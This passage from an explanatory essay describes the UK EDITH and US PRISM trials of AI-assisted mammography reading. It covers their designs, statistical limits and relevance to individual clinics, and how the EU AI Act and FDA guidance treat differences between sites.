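Britain's trial is called Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH). Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and describes three groups. In one, two people read each mammogram, as they do now. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI first sorts the mammograms by risk, then one person reads the low-risk images and two read the others, much as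 in MASAI.

EDITH's design is unusually informative about transport. Every center will run all three procedures, so each will have its own comparison group. The organizers will choose at random which approved AI tool each center uses. Near the end, researchers will run the competing tools on stored mammograms to see which works best with each manufacturer's machines. They will also compare accuracy by age, ethnicity and breast density.

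The main analysis will test whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target chosen to match MASAI, without causing more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Results for individual centers will be much less precise. With 30 equal centers, each group at a center would have about 7,300 women. If readers find eight cancers per 1,000, chance alone could shift a center's measured effect by about three per 1,000 either way. The researchers plan to use statistical models that account for women being grouped by center, but even a true standard deviation of 1.0 between centers might be hard to distinguish from chance.

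EDITH also includes a form of local checking. When a center joins, the AI may examine mammograms for a short time while two people still read them as usual. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this lets staff confirm the AI works as expected and get used to its results. EDITH will therefore measure the effect of AI after a set-up period, and a hospital that skips this step should be less confident of getting the same result.

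Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the health service will change its routine only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as current practice. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and British women are normally screened every three years, so complete data on interval cancers, part of that evidence, are unlikely before late 2031. The AI tools will probably have changed by then.

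EDITH will not settle the question for the American clinic, because its tools will not read tomosynthesis images. Women who have these images taken will get ordinary double reading. An American trial, the Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography (PRISM), does study tomosynthesis. According to DecenTrialz's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, it is already recruiting, and it randomly switches an AI tool on or off when radiologists read the examinations. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* says the trial will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms. Its goals include detecting more cancers and reducing unnecessary callbacks (UC Davis Health, 2025).

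PRISM's result should be much more useful than MASAI's to a clinic where one radiologist reads each tomosynthesis examination. But PRISM involves only six institutions, though with several clinics among them, so it will give at best a rough estimate of how much the effect varies across the country. If AI raised detection in Sweden, Britain and the United States despite their different machines and routines, a hospital in a fourth country would have much better reason to expect some benefit than it has now. If the results conflicted, the differences between the trials would help identify which conditions matter.

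### What the law requires

Regulators set requirements for data and testing, but they do not require a hospital or developer to list a model's features before using it at a new site.

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect that setting is presumed to meet this requirement. The Act also requires developers to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. This requirement resembles Ratti and Zuchowski's boundaries of reliability.

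Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on August 2, 2027, for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

Article 10(4) sets requirements for data, so a developer can comply without measuring the effect on patients in each setting. It is also unclear how narrow a "setting" is. A developer could comply without testing the machines at a particular hospital if all European screening programs count as one setting, but hardly any developer could comply if every hospital is a separate one.

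The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses site differences mainly through nonbinding guidance. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers use test data that represent the intended patients and come from several sites, and that they examine how performance varies among relevant groups and conditions. Separate guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024 lets manufacturers use change protocols. These can include changes that differ between hospitals, provided the manufacturer specifies how it will test them.

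That could make it easier to reset a threshold for a new scanner without a new application each time. But approval of a protocol would not show how the hospital's doctors will respond to the tool.
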